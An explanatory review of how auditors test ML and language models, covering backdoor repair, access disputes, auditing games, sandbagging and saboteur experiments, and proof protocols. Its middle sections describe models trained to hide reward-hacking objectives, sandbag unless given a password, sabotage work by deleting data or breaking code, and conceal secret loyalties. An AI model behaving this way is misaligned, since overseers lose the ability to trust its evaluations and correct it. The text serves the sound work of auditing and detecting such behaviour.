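18 · ln(12/η) / (γ²ε_R²)

inputs from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For the same probe and accuracy, that is about 61,700 inputs of each kind.

However, the estimator behind this bound is wrong. It corrects the average losses of flagged and unflagged inputs without accounting for the different sizes of the two groups. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers with a loss of 1, all others have a loss of 0, and the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The true expected loss is 0.1, but Srivastava's estimate approaches about −0.02 no matter how many samples the auditor collects.

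The mistake can be fixed, but the probe then adds little to this task. An auditor who can measure the loss on deployment inputs can average it, and 738 inputs are enough for the accuracy in the example. An auditor who can measure losses only on test inputs will see too few triggers. If one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, 61,700 inputs contain about six, and a probe with 90% specificity falsely flags about 6,200 others. The probe is more useful for estimating how often triggers occur, or for choosing which inputs a person should examine. Both uses require some knowledge of the probe's sensitivity, and measuring sensitivity requires examples of triggers.

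### Repair without detection

An auditor who cannot tell whether h contains a planted change may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes methods for doing this that need only queries to h. The methods depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on how the attacker built h.

If a few large Fourier coefficients determine most of the correct function, the auditor can repair the whole function at once by estimating those coefficients from h and building a new function from them. Changing h on a share ε of inputs moves each coefficient by at most 2ε, so a rare trigger has almost no effect on the new function. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function over real-valued inputs, the auditor can instead correct the output for one input at a time, much as self-correction does for linear functions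 of yes/no facts. This takes less computation when only some inputs matter.

The auditor never learns whether h was tampered with and must insist that the owner deploy the repaired version. The repair also removes correct behaviour that doesn't fit the assumed structure. If a lender's records contain a genuine exception for a few applicants, the method cannot distinguish it from a planted one. Loan repayment follows no known linear or polynomial rule closely enough to justify the assumption, so these methods would not give the lender a trustworthy predictor.

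Rules P and R do not need the assumption. The wrapper that refuses applicants without verified income removes every planted breach of rule P, and the one that fixes the protected fact removes every planted breach of rule R. Neither wrapper protects the accuracy of the remaining decisions. An attacker could still make h grant loans to applicants who have verified income but will never repay, and both wrappers would let those decisions through.

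## Experiments with auditors of language models

Large language models are far beyond what formal verifiers can handle, so their auditors collect evidence instead of proofs, by talking to the model, examining its activations or training it further. Auditors and researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments in which auditors examine models with known faults.

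### The dispute over black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have white-box access, which they take to include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). They also call for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

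An auditor with a model's weights can compute how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to construct inputs on which the model fails. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open model whose weights they had, and found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. So an auditor without a model's weights can construct inputs on an open model instead, though this is less reliable. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, since training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety measures.

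Casper and colleagues also think that activations can provide evidence for approving a model. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Conversations with the chatbot can reveal pandering, but finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't pander. If a classifier could not predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike. But a capable chatbot would rarely pass this test, because a model that can follow a conversation about the user's politics must represent those politics somewhere in its activations.

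Casper and colleagues argued that a black-box auditor cannot try every input and has to guess which ones matter. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe, that she uses all the historical data she can get and so sees how a system treated actual people. She thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause to engineers, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix faults would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't care if a system's reasoning is flawed, as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

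O'Neil's argument is stronger when the criterion is about averages, such as similar loan rates for women and men. Historical decisions come from the distribution that matters, and the system couldn't have changed its behavior for an audit because it was serving customers at the time (though an owner could falsify the records). But a new model has no history, and past data contain little evidence about a rare trigger or an untried kind of attack. Casper and colleagues have such failures in mind when they call black-box methods unreliable. O'Neil's reply also doesn't help an auditor who has to enforce a ban on reading the protected fact.

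Cen and Alur offer a way to decide case by case whether queries are enough for an audit. The auditor first writes down the criterion, the presumption and the tolerated rate of error, then states assumptions about how the evidence arises, such as which distribution the inputs follow and which functions the system might compute. If queries are enough to construct a test with acceptable error rates, the auditor needs nothing more. Otherwise, the auditor can see which information is missing. For New York City's Local Law 144, Cen and Alur conclude that the auditor needs to know the distribution of job applicants but see no clear need for anything else besides queries, because the law concerns selection rates. By the same reasoning, an auditor looking for a hidden trigger needs more than queries, because finding one could take too many of them.

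The presumption also affects how much data an owner will hand over. Suppose an auditor has a lender's decisions on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the loan rates may differ by at most 5 points. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly overturning the presumption. By Hoeffding's inequality, overturning a presumption of compliance takes an observed gap of about 10.5 points. Overturning a presumption of breach would take a gap of half a point below zero, which is impossible. A lender presumed compliant therefore has a reason to release as little data as it can, while a lender presumed in breach has a reason to release more. Local Law 144 requires a "statistically significant" audit without stating the presumption. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the city presumes compliance, an employer whose tool complies may therefore keep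 supplying data and never get a significant result.

Cen and Alur are wary of auditing the training data or the training procedure in place of the model, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently. But information about either can still help an auditor decide where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts, which amplified emotional content. Facebook noticed the problem only in 2019. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the objective might have made the company justify or drop it.

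### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed this way of testing audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found it.

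People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to the agents' success.

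This supports Casper and colleagues, because a black-box auditor would have had neither tool. However, the training data may have been unusually informative, since the researchers planted the fault through training. Anthropic also developed and evaluated the agents on the same game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

*AuditBench* tests 56 models instead of one. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigates every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ends each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is correct. The agent can always chat with the model and set the model's instructions. Three more black-box tools change the form of the conversation.

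- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text that has no chat formatting.
- User sampling: the model writes the user's next message in place of its own reply.
- Prefilling: the agent writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model carries on from there.

In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second AI model writes many different prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Another configuration gives the agent reports from an automated auditor, introduced in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), that tries to provoke misbehaviour in long conversations.

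| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded black-box tools performed best, ahead of every white-box tool. The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest type of model to audit, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. On those models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The hardest type had learned from sample conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On that type, the average success rate was 22.2%, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

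One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent that only chats with the model has no reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and the white-box tools did not help. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

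Another model is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, revealed features related to AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, both without access to the activations.

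These black-box tools need more access than an ordinary customer's chat window provides. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts having the model continue an unfinished user message as black-box access, but notes that standard interfaces do not offer this. An auditor negotiating for black-box access should therefore ask for this feature explicitly.

The ranking of the tools also depends on how well the agent uses them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with reports used their questions to follow up on what Petri had flagged. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. In another case, the planted behaviour was to hard-code the answers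 to test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, as the agent. A more capable model might get more out of the white-box tools. All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted fault, so an agent that rejected every model would always be right, and the benchmark cannot measure false rejections. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent can name a fault that it knows to exist, and its ten guesses leave some room for luck.

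### Telling faulty models from sound ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as decoys. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three, the decoys, performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

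A blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts of their tests and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers but rejected all three sound models, so it reached one correct verdict, while approving all five models would have produced three.

The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked like a lack of ability. The models that were not sandbagging also had odd habits that looked suspicious. The probes were more effective and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, so the blue team could not tell which detections to trust.

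The blue team then had another 80 person-hours with the same models and permission to train them on up to 16 correct answers to a test. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. The team caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

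An auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is does not have to determine whether it is hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on examples from the test before measuring what it can do. The auditor needs correct answers from that same test, because training on other tests did not restore the hidden ability. They also caution that a model that underperforms without having been trained to may be harder to unlock than one trained to underperform unless given a password.

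The auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results and classified all five models correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

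On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared in the overall report and the average scores, because even the two sound models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. An auditor that relies on averages can therefore miss a clear counterexample it already has.

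Nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues do not claim that the audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage. The auditor also worked at Anthropic, which helped because the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on the company's internal tasks. An outsider who couldn't imitate those tasks would have found it harder to tell the saboteurs from the sound models. This is an argument for giving auditors outside-the-box access, even if they then only query the model.

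Queries may not reveal a narrower fault at all. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors could not detect a model's secret loyalty until somebody told them whom it favoured.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

The researchers in all these experiments chose faults they could define and confirm, so the results don't show how well auditors would find a fault nobody had thought of. The auditors also knew that at least some of the models had something to find, which gave them a reason to keep searching after an hour of normal answers. In a real audit, those answers may mean that the model is sound.

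Planting a fault can damage a model's other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 models from an existing collection, each following a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car, and planted the same rules by a different training method. The original 80 scored 14% lower on a test of conversation than the model they were made from, and the new versions recovered much of the loss. They then applied the logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The more a model's general abilities had recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. In a second collection, of 19 models, the tool also worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities.

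These are correlations, and neither collection was AuditBench, but they suggest that experiments on damaged models can make a white-box tool look worse than it would be on a real one. Experiments could also make a tool look better than it would be on a real model, because a short burst of training on one subject can leave traces in the activations that point directly to that subject. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more gradually. It is not clear which effect is larger.

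Auditors can avoid the problem by studying models without planted faults, but then nobody knows which faults the models have. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour. Each transcript of this misbehaviour is evidence against a model, but nobody can count the faults that Petri missed.

### What outside auditors can get

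According to Casper and colleagues, all publicly known outside audits of the leading AI systems were black-box as of January 2024. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* found much the same for unreleased models in October 2025. Developers worry that their models or trade secrets will leak, and a more thorough audit might also expose faults that embarrass them or make them liable.

Casper and colleagues think that developers can limit the risk of leaks without restricting auditors to queries. A developer could run the auditor's programs on its own servers, letting the auditor analyse activations or fine-tune the model without copying the weights. This is difficult because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial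 auditors already handle confidential information under contracts, professional standards and laws on conflicts of interest.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, and source code usually doesn't contain them, so an auditor who wanted to use probes or fine-tuning would have to obtain access under "other technical means".

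In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle use every method the auditors in these experiments used, and would also know the company's internal tasks. But the commitments are voluntary, unlike a request under Article 92. An evaluator's independence will depend on who can end the arrangement and whether the evaluator may publish a rejection.

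## Checking a proof supplied by the model's owner

A lender that has run its predictor on millions of files knows far more about it than an auditor with a small budget. The lender also wants an approval, so the auditor cannot take its word. But the auditor can ask for evidence that takes a lot of work to produce and little to check. A single forbidden loan is such evidence for a rejection, and interactive proofs can sometimes provide it for an approval.

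In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince the verifier that a claim is true. Here the owner is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use the two standard conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true (or close enough) and the owner follows the protocol, the auditor approves with probability at least 2/3.
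- Soundness: if the claim is too far from the truth, the auditor approves with probability at most 1/3, whatever the owner does.

Completeness limits false rejections and soundness limits false approvals. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error rarer. Soundness must hold even against an owner who has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the predictor and the distribution. The auditor's main advantage is that the owner can't predict the auditor's random choices.

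### Is the predictor nearly the best in its class?

Suppose a regulator requires a lender's predictor to be nearly as accurate as the best function in some class H. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call the task of checking this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning. If L(h) is the error rate of h under D, the predictor passes if

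L(h) ≤ min L(f) + ε, with the minimum over all f in H.

The auditor can estimate L(h) from a random sample. The minimum is much harder to estimate, and without it the auditor cannot tell whether an error rate of 15% is excellent or poor. Learning a nearly optimal function would answer the question, but it takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension of H. (If the auditor already knows that some function in H makes no errors, an estimate of L(h) is enough.)

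The owner can help by proving that every function in H makes many errors. Suppose the owner is a lender and H contains the rules that predict repayment for everyone whose credit score is above some cut-off. The owner points out that 10% of all applicants score below 400 and repay, while 10% score above 600 and default. A cut-off of 400 or more is wrong about all the low-scoring repayers, and a lower cut-off is wrong about all the high-scoring defaulters, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. If the lender's own cut-off is wrong about 11%, its error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest possible in H. The auditor can check all these figures with a random sample of applicants.

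Checking takes fewer examples than learning when a rule has many cut-offs, say one for each of d regions. Learning them all takes on the order of d examples, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the auditor can check d certificates like the one above with only about √d. The auditor tests whether the distribution as a whole matches the owner's description, instead of measuring the shares in each region separately, and the number of samples this test needs grows only as the square root of the number of categories. With 10,000 regions, that means about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε. The guarantee is weaker, since it allows an error rate of up to twice the minimum plus ε, but without the owner's help even this guarantee would take nearly d examples.

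For another class in the same paper, the owner's help barely reduces the number of examples the auditor needs. There are about d² kinds of applicant, and each function in the class predicts repayment for exactly half of them. If everybody repays, the best function in the class is the one that predicts default for the rarest half. The auditor has to know a good deal about how common each kind of applicant is to recognise that function. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this takes at least on the order of d examples whatever the owner does, which is about as many as learning takes.

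Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that for every class the auditor needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, so the square-root reduction is the best possible. They also give a protocol that comes close to this bound for functions that output 1 on a union of d intervals, without allowing twice the minimum error. But an honest owner needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples in this protocol. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the auditor uses about 32,000 examples, compared with a million for learning. The owner uses a trillion, which few owners could supply.

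The owner can also supply a kind of data the auditor lacks. Some functions are hard to learn unless the learner can choose inputs and observe the correct outputs. A laboratory can do this by testing chemical compounds, but a lender would have to make loans to the chosen applicants. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the auditor runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and passes its queries to the owner. The auditor arranges the queries so that its own random examples already answer some of them. The owner doesn't know which ones, so any false answer risks being caught.

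*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols of this kind that need far fewer examples. When D is uniform, the auditor needs on the order of 2^k random examples to find a function nearly as good as the best one that uses only k facts, however many facts a file contains. The paper also shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest owner has unlimited computing power. This is consistent with the lower bound of √d because Gur and colleagues assume that identical files always have the same outcome, while the hard case in Mutreja and Shafer's proof has identical files with random outcomes. Loans resemble the hard case, because one applicant may repay while another with the same 20 facts does not.

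### Rechecking a few of the owner's results

Most criteria compare a rate with a fixed number, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the best function in a class could achieve. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot answers 80% of tax questions correctly, and an expert has to grade each answer as right or wrong. The auditor wants to approve if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of the claim and reject if it is more than 3 percentage points away. The gap between these limits is g = 0.02. Couteau and colleagues describe a simple spot-checking protocol for such claims.

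1. The company fixes the model and the grading instructions.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of questions and sends it to the company.
3. The company runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and reports every grade.
4. The auditor rejects if the average of the reported grades is too far from 80%.
5. The auditor picks a few of the questions at random, runs the model on them and grades the answers. If any grade differs from the company's, the auditor rejects.

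The company must report all its grades before it learns which ones the auditor will recheck. If the claim is false, the correct grades for the sample will probably average far from 80%, so the company has to falsify enough grades to hide the difference. Any grade the auditor rechecks could then be a false one.

The company grades on the order of 1/g² = 2,500 answers and the auditor on the order of 1/g = 50, but the constants are large. Hoeffding's inequality requires 73,778 questions for the sample average to be within half a point of the true rate with 95% probability. If the auditor accepts reported averages within 1.5 points of the claim, a true claim fails at most 5% of the time. To pass with a false claim, the company usually has to falsify more than 1% of the grades, and an auditor who rechecks 299 grades will miss every falsified one at most 5% of the time. Including unlucky samples,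 a false claim passes at most 7.5% of the time. An auditor working alone would have to grade 18,445 answers for similar error rates. The company's help cuts the auditor's grading by a factor of about 60 but requires four times as many questions.

In a second protocol, the company reports only the total number of correct answers. The auditor secretly picks one question. The company divides the sample into two halves and states the total for each, then does the same for the half that contains the auditor's question, and so on. After about 17 divisions, one question is left, and the auditor checks its grade. The totals must add up at every step, so an error in the overall total must appear in some of the individual grades. One run exposes the error with probability at least equal to the error in the reported average. This protocol shortens the company's messages, but it reduces total communication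 only slightly as long as the auditor has to send the whole sample.

Neither protocol helps much with a rule like P, where the claimed rate of violations is zero. An auditor working alone needs only 149 checks to catch a violation rate above 2% with 95% probability. With the owner's help, the auditor still needs on the order of 1/g checks, because an owner who wants to hide a violation can report a normal result for that input, and the auditor will discover the lie only by rechecking it.

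### Why the auditor still needs fresh samples

The company can take over most of the grading, but not the sampling. Suppose grading takes no work because the input shows the answer, as when a lender makes a claim about the share of applicants who are self-employed. The share is 50% in one population and 54% in another. A dishonest lender in the second population can behave exactly as an honest lender would in the first, inventing data where necessary, so its messages don't help the auditor tell the populations apart. The auditor has to do that from the sample alone, which takes on the order of 1/g² applicants. Couteau and colleagues prove this for rates that are not close to 0 or 1, regardless of how many messages the parties exchange.

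Suppose the data are generated by a public program that turns a random seed into a tax question. The auditor can then send a short description of all the seeds and generate only the questions it rechecks. This means running the generator on the order of 1/g times instead of 1/g².

Several auditors can also share one set of questions. After the company has fixed the model and everyone has agreed on the criteria, a public lottery draw determines the seeds. The company evaluates the model once, and each auditor rechecks a few results. By Couteau and colleagues' formula, 165,881 questions are enough to estimate the rates for all 100 criteria in a set of 100 to within half a percentage point with 95% probability. That is only 2.2 times as many as one criterion needs. The company can reuse the model's answers for every criterion, but may need an expert to grade them again for each. Each auditor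 must keep secret which results it will recheck until the company has reported its results.

The certificate applies to generated questions, and real users may ask different ones. If the two distributions differ by at most τ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), any overall rate can differ by at most τ. Rates within small groups can differ much more. With τ = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5% of the generated questions, the difference could be 20 percentage points, since one fifth of the group might have the opposite result among real questions. Couteau and colleagues' bound is looser and allows 50 points. Their protocols do not estimate τ, so someone has to establish separately that the generator is realistic.

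### When the graders disagree

Two experts may grade the same answer differently, so the auditor can't treat every mismatch as a lie. If the company's expert and the auditor's disagree on at most a share ρ of answers, even an honest company can produce mismatches at a rate of up to ρ. The same disagreement can hide some of a dishonest company's mismatches, which lowers the minimum rate its lie must cause from g to g − ρ. Couteau and colleagues have the auditor reject if the mismatch rate exceeds g/2, which separates honest from dishonest companies only if g > 2ρ.

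For g = 0.02 and ρ = 0.005, the effective gap is 0.01. The company must then grade on the order of 10,000 answers and the auditor 200, four times as many as with identical graders. With ρ = 0.01, the protocol stops working. If experts disagree on 5% of answers, the gap between the approved and rejected rates must exceed 10 points, which is too coarse for many criteria. The auditor must also know a bound on ρ beforehand, because the protocol does not establish one. Without that bound, the auditor could not distinguish a lenient expert from a dishonest one.

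For numerical scores, the experts may also differ by up to γ on the remaining answers. The effective gap is then g − 2κ, where κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. If the experts' scores are always close but rarely identical, the auditor can save work by ignoring differences of up to γ. In one of Couteau and colleagues' examples, this reduces the leading term in the number of rechecks from 2,100 to 100.

### Proofs about a model that stays secret

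Spot-checking assumes that the auditor and the company run the same fixed model. If the auditor can only query the model through the company's server, the company could answer with a different model that fits the false grades. Giving the auditor a copy of the weights would prevent this, but many companies refuse to share them.

The company can also use cryptography to prove claims about its model without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that it computes from the weights and some secret random bits. The string does not reveal the weights, and the company cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. The company can then give zero-knowledge proofs of statements such as "the committed model outputs y on input x". Under the standard definition, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives, a proof is zero-knowledge if, for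 every true claim, somebody without the prover's knowledge could have generated nearly the same distribution of messages. The auditor therefore learns only that the claim is true, though the auditor usually knows the model's architecture already and can see any outputs in the claim.

For simple predictors, one such proof can cover every input. Suppose a lender commits to a scorecard with 20 weights and proves that the weight on the protected fact is zero. The auditor then knows that the scorecard satisfies rule R for all 1,048,576 applicants, without learning the other 19 weights. For a decision tree, the lender can prove that no branch tests the protected fact.

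For a neural network, the owner usually proves that individual runs were computed correctly. The proof system translates the run into equations between whole numbers, and the proof shows that the owner knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations. Additions and multiplications translate directly, but functions such as ReLU need an extra step, often a check against a lookup table of permitted inputs and outputs. The owner may have to round the weights, in which case the proof applies only to the rounded network, and the owner must deploy that version.

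Researchers have proved runs of image classifiers on ordinary computers, but proving a run takes far more computation than the run itself, and larger models require more. Language models add to the computation because they do a separate computation for each piece of text they write. Spot-checking can reduce the number of proofs. Suppose one proof takes ten minutes. Proving all 73,778 of the chatbot's answers would take 512 days on one machine. If the company instead commits to the model, reports all the grades and proves only 299 answers that the auditor picks, the proofs would take about 50 hours. The auditor still has to grade those 299 answers. If the chatbot chooses its words partly at random, the parties must also fix the random numbers in advance.

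A proof that a computation ran correctly does not show that its result is good. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a company, paid to train a client's model, that could prove it ran the agreed algorithm even though the model might be poor because the training data were skewed or the training went badly. *Refereed Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes existing proof systems because most verify that a specific algorithm ran, not how well a given opaque model performs. A correct proof about an evaluation can also mislead. A lender might truthfully prove that its predictor is 99% accurate on 10,000 loans after choosing the 10,000 easiest. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the loans after the lender has committed to the predictor.

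### Training the prover and the verifier

All these protocols need a claim that both parties can state exactly. Some claims are hard to state exactly, such as the claim that a program does what its English description requires. Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks to act as prover and verifier for such claims. The verifier learns to question a more capable but untrustworthy prover by training on examples with known answers.

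The experiment used Python programs from a set of coding challenges. For each challenge, the researchers took two correct solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the verifiers were copies of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The two best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. One used a single prover, and the other used two that could not communicate, so that the verifier could cross-examine them.

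Part of this gain may come from a weakness in how Hammond and Adam-Day trained the verifier that worked alone. It rejected too many programs, and training it only on examples it had already judged correctly made the problem worse. When the researchers replaced some of its answers in the training data with the true ones, it became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

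Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a valid interactive proof corresponds to an equilibrium of a suitable game between prover and verifier. The theorem concerns the worst case over all inputs, and training does not guarantee that the networks reach the equilibrium. A verifier that rejects false claims from the provers used in training may still accept them from a different prover. The researchers therefore warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety, and note that it partly trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. Their experiment used models from 2024, and more capable ones could improve both the verifier's questions and the prover's deceptions.

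### A valid proof of an inadequate claim

A lender could commit to the predictor that grants loans only to black men and white women, and prove that its loan rates are equal across genders and across races. The proof would be valid, but the criterion would be flawed. Couteau and colleagues similarly point out that a certificate of accuracy is only as reliable as the labels, and that a certificate of harmlessness depends on the procedure for judging harm.

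Secrecy makes such omissions harder to notice. An auditor with the weights or a large set of transcripts may come across a fault that nobody had listed, as Anthropic's researcher did in the game with saboteurs. A zero-knowledge proof is designed to withhold that material. The auditor can still ask for proofs of further claims about the same committed model, but has to think of them first. An auditor who accepts zero-knowledge proofs in place of access should therefore keep the right to add claims after the owner has committed to the model.

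## Retraining after a rejection and changing the model after approval

An owner whose predictor fails an audit will usually retrain it and submit it again, so the verdict works as a training signal. How much the auditor reveals beyond the verdict affects how quickly the owner can find an acceptable predictor, or one that passes without being acceptable.

### What a learner gains from a rejection

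In 1988 Dana Angluin studied a learner who submits a whole function to a teacher, which is called an equivalence query. The teacher either accepts the function or returns a counterexample, here an input on which the function is wrong, together with the correct output. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a membership query, in which the learner asks about a single input. The teacher accepts only one target function, like an auditor who demands exact agreement with a private rule f. Rule P is far easier to satisfy, since a predictor that refuses everybody passes on the first attempt.

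In the restricted version of the model, the teacher answers only yes or no. Each "no" rules out one function, so a learner who knows that the target is one of N functions may need N − 1 rejections to find it. There are more than 2^190 scorecards over 20 facts, so a lender could never find a particular scorecard this way.

Counterexamples make the search much shorter. Suppose the learner may submit any function and always submits the majority vote of the scorecards that still fit. Each counterexample is an input on which the majority is wrong, so it rules out at least half of those scorecards. Since there are fewer than 2^400 scorecards to begin with, fewer than 400 rejections are enough.

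The majority vote of several scorecards may not be a scorecard, and a learner who may submit only functions from the class can face many more rejections. Suppose the class consists of the 1,048,576 predictors that each grant a loan to exactly one applicant. A hostile auditor can answer each wrong submission by naming the applicant it wrongly approves, which rules out only that predictor, so the learner may be rejected 1,048,575 times before submitting the right one. Chase and Freitag (2019) point out in *Bounds in Query Learning* that the problem disappears if the learner may also submit the predictor that refuses everybody, because the only possible counterexample is then the applicant who should get the loan.

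*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the restriction on submissions but makes the auditor less hostile. In the example, a wrong submission differs from the target on two applicants, the one it singles out and the right one. If the auditor reports one of the two at random, the learner finds out the right applicant half the time, so it needs about three submissions on average.

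Their argument for random counterexamples works for any finite class of N functions. Among the functions that still fit, the learner submits the function h that agrees with the majority of them on the largest share of inputs. Where h and the target c give the same output, they agree with the majority equally often. Where their outputs differ, h must therefore agree with the majority at least as often as c does. Only one of them can agree with it on any such input, so c does at most half of the time. A random counterexample thus has at least an even chance of ruling out at least half of the remaining functions, and about 2 log₂ N rejections are enough on average.

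Braverman and colleagues extend this to any auditor whose choice of counterexample would be the same if h and c swapped roles, such as one who reports the first disagreement on a fixed list. They replace log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force the best learner to make when it predicts outputs for one input at a time. If there are k possible outputs and the auditor says that an output is wrong without giving the right one, their bound grows by a factor of about k log k.

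Sometimes a learner cannot make up for missing counterexamples with other information. A finite automaton is a simple program that reads text symbol by symbol and has a fixed number of states. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no learner can identify every automaton with a polynomial number of queries if wrong submissions are answered only with "no", even if the learner can also ask about individual inputs. In the proof, the target accepts a single word of n symbols, and each query rules out at most one such word. A polynomial number of queries is enough if the learner also receives counterexamples.

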